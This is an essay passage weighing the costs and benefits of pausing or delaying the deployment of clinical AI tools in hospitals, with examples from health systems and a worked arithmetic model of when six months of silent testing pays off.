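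In *The case for slowing down clinical AI deployment*, Anders (2024), the chief medical officer of a health software company, calls for a pause so that developers can gather better data, run more validation studies and agree on standards. These are good aims, but a general pause would not fund any of the studies, and it would hold back well-tested tools along with untested ones. Anders also misreports the study behind the argument, saying it found that makers had trained many devices without real patient data. The study actually found that many devices lacked published clinical validation.

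Researchers who want more evidence have proposed better-designed delays. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. In *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they told AuntMinnie that they were not calling for slower innovation. Their plan suits common, serious conditions. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial could detect a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but it would be far too small to measure interval cancers in breast screening. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, similar to NICE's time-limited recommendations. Patients could use the tool while the maker collected the data.

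Hospitals' reasons for refusing tools vary in the same way. In *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review), 62.5% of the health system leaders surveyed named misinterpreted data as the top risk of AI without human oversight. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight respondents. The worry is reasonable, and a hospital can test it by comparing the AI's reading with a clinician's on the same patients, which it can't do if it simply refuses the tool.

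Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio offers a better model, though not for a diagnostic tool. It waited to connect chatbots to its files until it had finished security work on the files, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, so the delay had a purpose and an end. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, the technology chief of Reid Health in Indiana recalls learning that "a promising tool is not a good enough reason to start". Reid Health now decides what problem it wants to solve before it looks at products, which takes some time but gives it a result to measure.

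In Bruce's *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (October 2026), leaders at health systems including Reid Health and Mass General Brigham named AI uses they still refuse. Such a refusal is more useful if the hospital also says what evidence would change its mind. Many hospitals could not easily produce that evidence themselves. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated environment for testing it. A system without one may spend most of the wait in meetings rather than testing the tool.

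### When are six more months of testing worth it?

Suppose that a health service can install a tool now or run it silently for six months first. If the tool works, it will spare 20 patients a year from serious harm. If it has a hidden fault, it will seriously harm 20 a year until somebody notices. That takes 15 months, the median time from authorisation to recall in Ren and colleagues' data. Silent running would reveal the fault 80% of the time. If p is the chance that the tool has such a fault, the two sides are:

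harm avoided = p × 0.8 × 20 × 1.25 = 20p

benefit lost = (1 − p) × 20 × 0.5 = 10(1 − p)

The test is worth doing when the first is larger than the second, which happens when p is above one-third. The table shows some invented cases.

| Tool | Patients spared per year if it works | Chance of a hidden fault | Harm avoided by testing | Benefit lost by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven at many similar hospitals | 20 | 5% | 1.0 | 9.5 |
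| Tested at a few other hospitals | 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Tested only by its maker | 20 | 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Proven, but with a small benefit | 2 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Six months of testing would harm patients in the first two cases and help them in the third. In the last case the harm and benefit are about equal, because patients lose so little by waiting. The chest X-ray alerts in LungIMPACT hardly changed the date of diagnosis, so a tool like that can be tested for longer before use than one that brings sepsis treatment forward by hours.

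The chance of a fault is the hardest number to estimate. Ren and colleagues' one-year recall risks of 4% to 5% are probably too low, since a maker may not recall a tool whose cut-off is wrong for one hospital. The example also leaves out money and treats all serious harms as equal.

The length of the test matters as much as the chance of a fault. If one month reveals as many faults as six, as it might for sepsis at a large hospital, the benefit lost falls to about 1.7(1 − p) and the test is worthwhile once the chance of a fault passes 8%. A test would then be worthwhile for the tool tested at a few other hospitals. While a form waits in a queue, the 80% becomes zero, so the wait avoids no harm and patients lose the full benefit.
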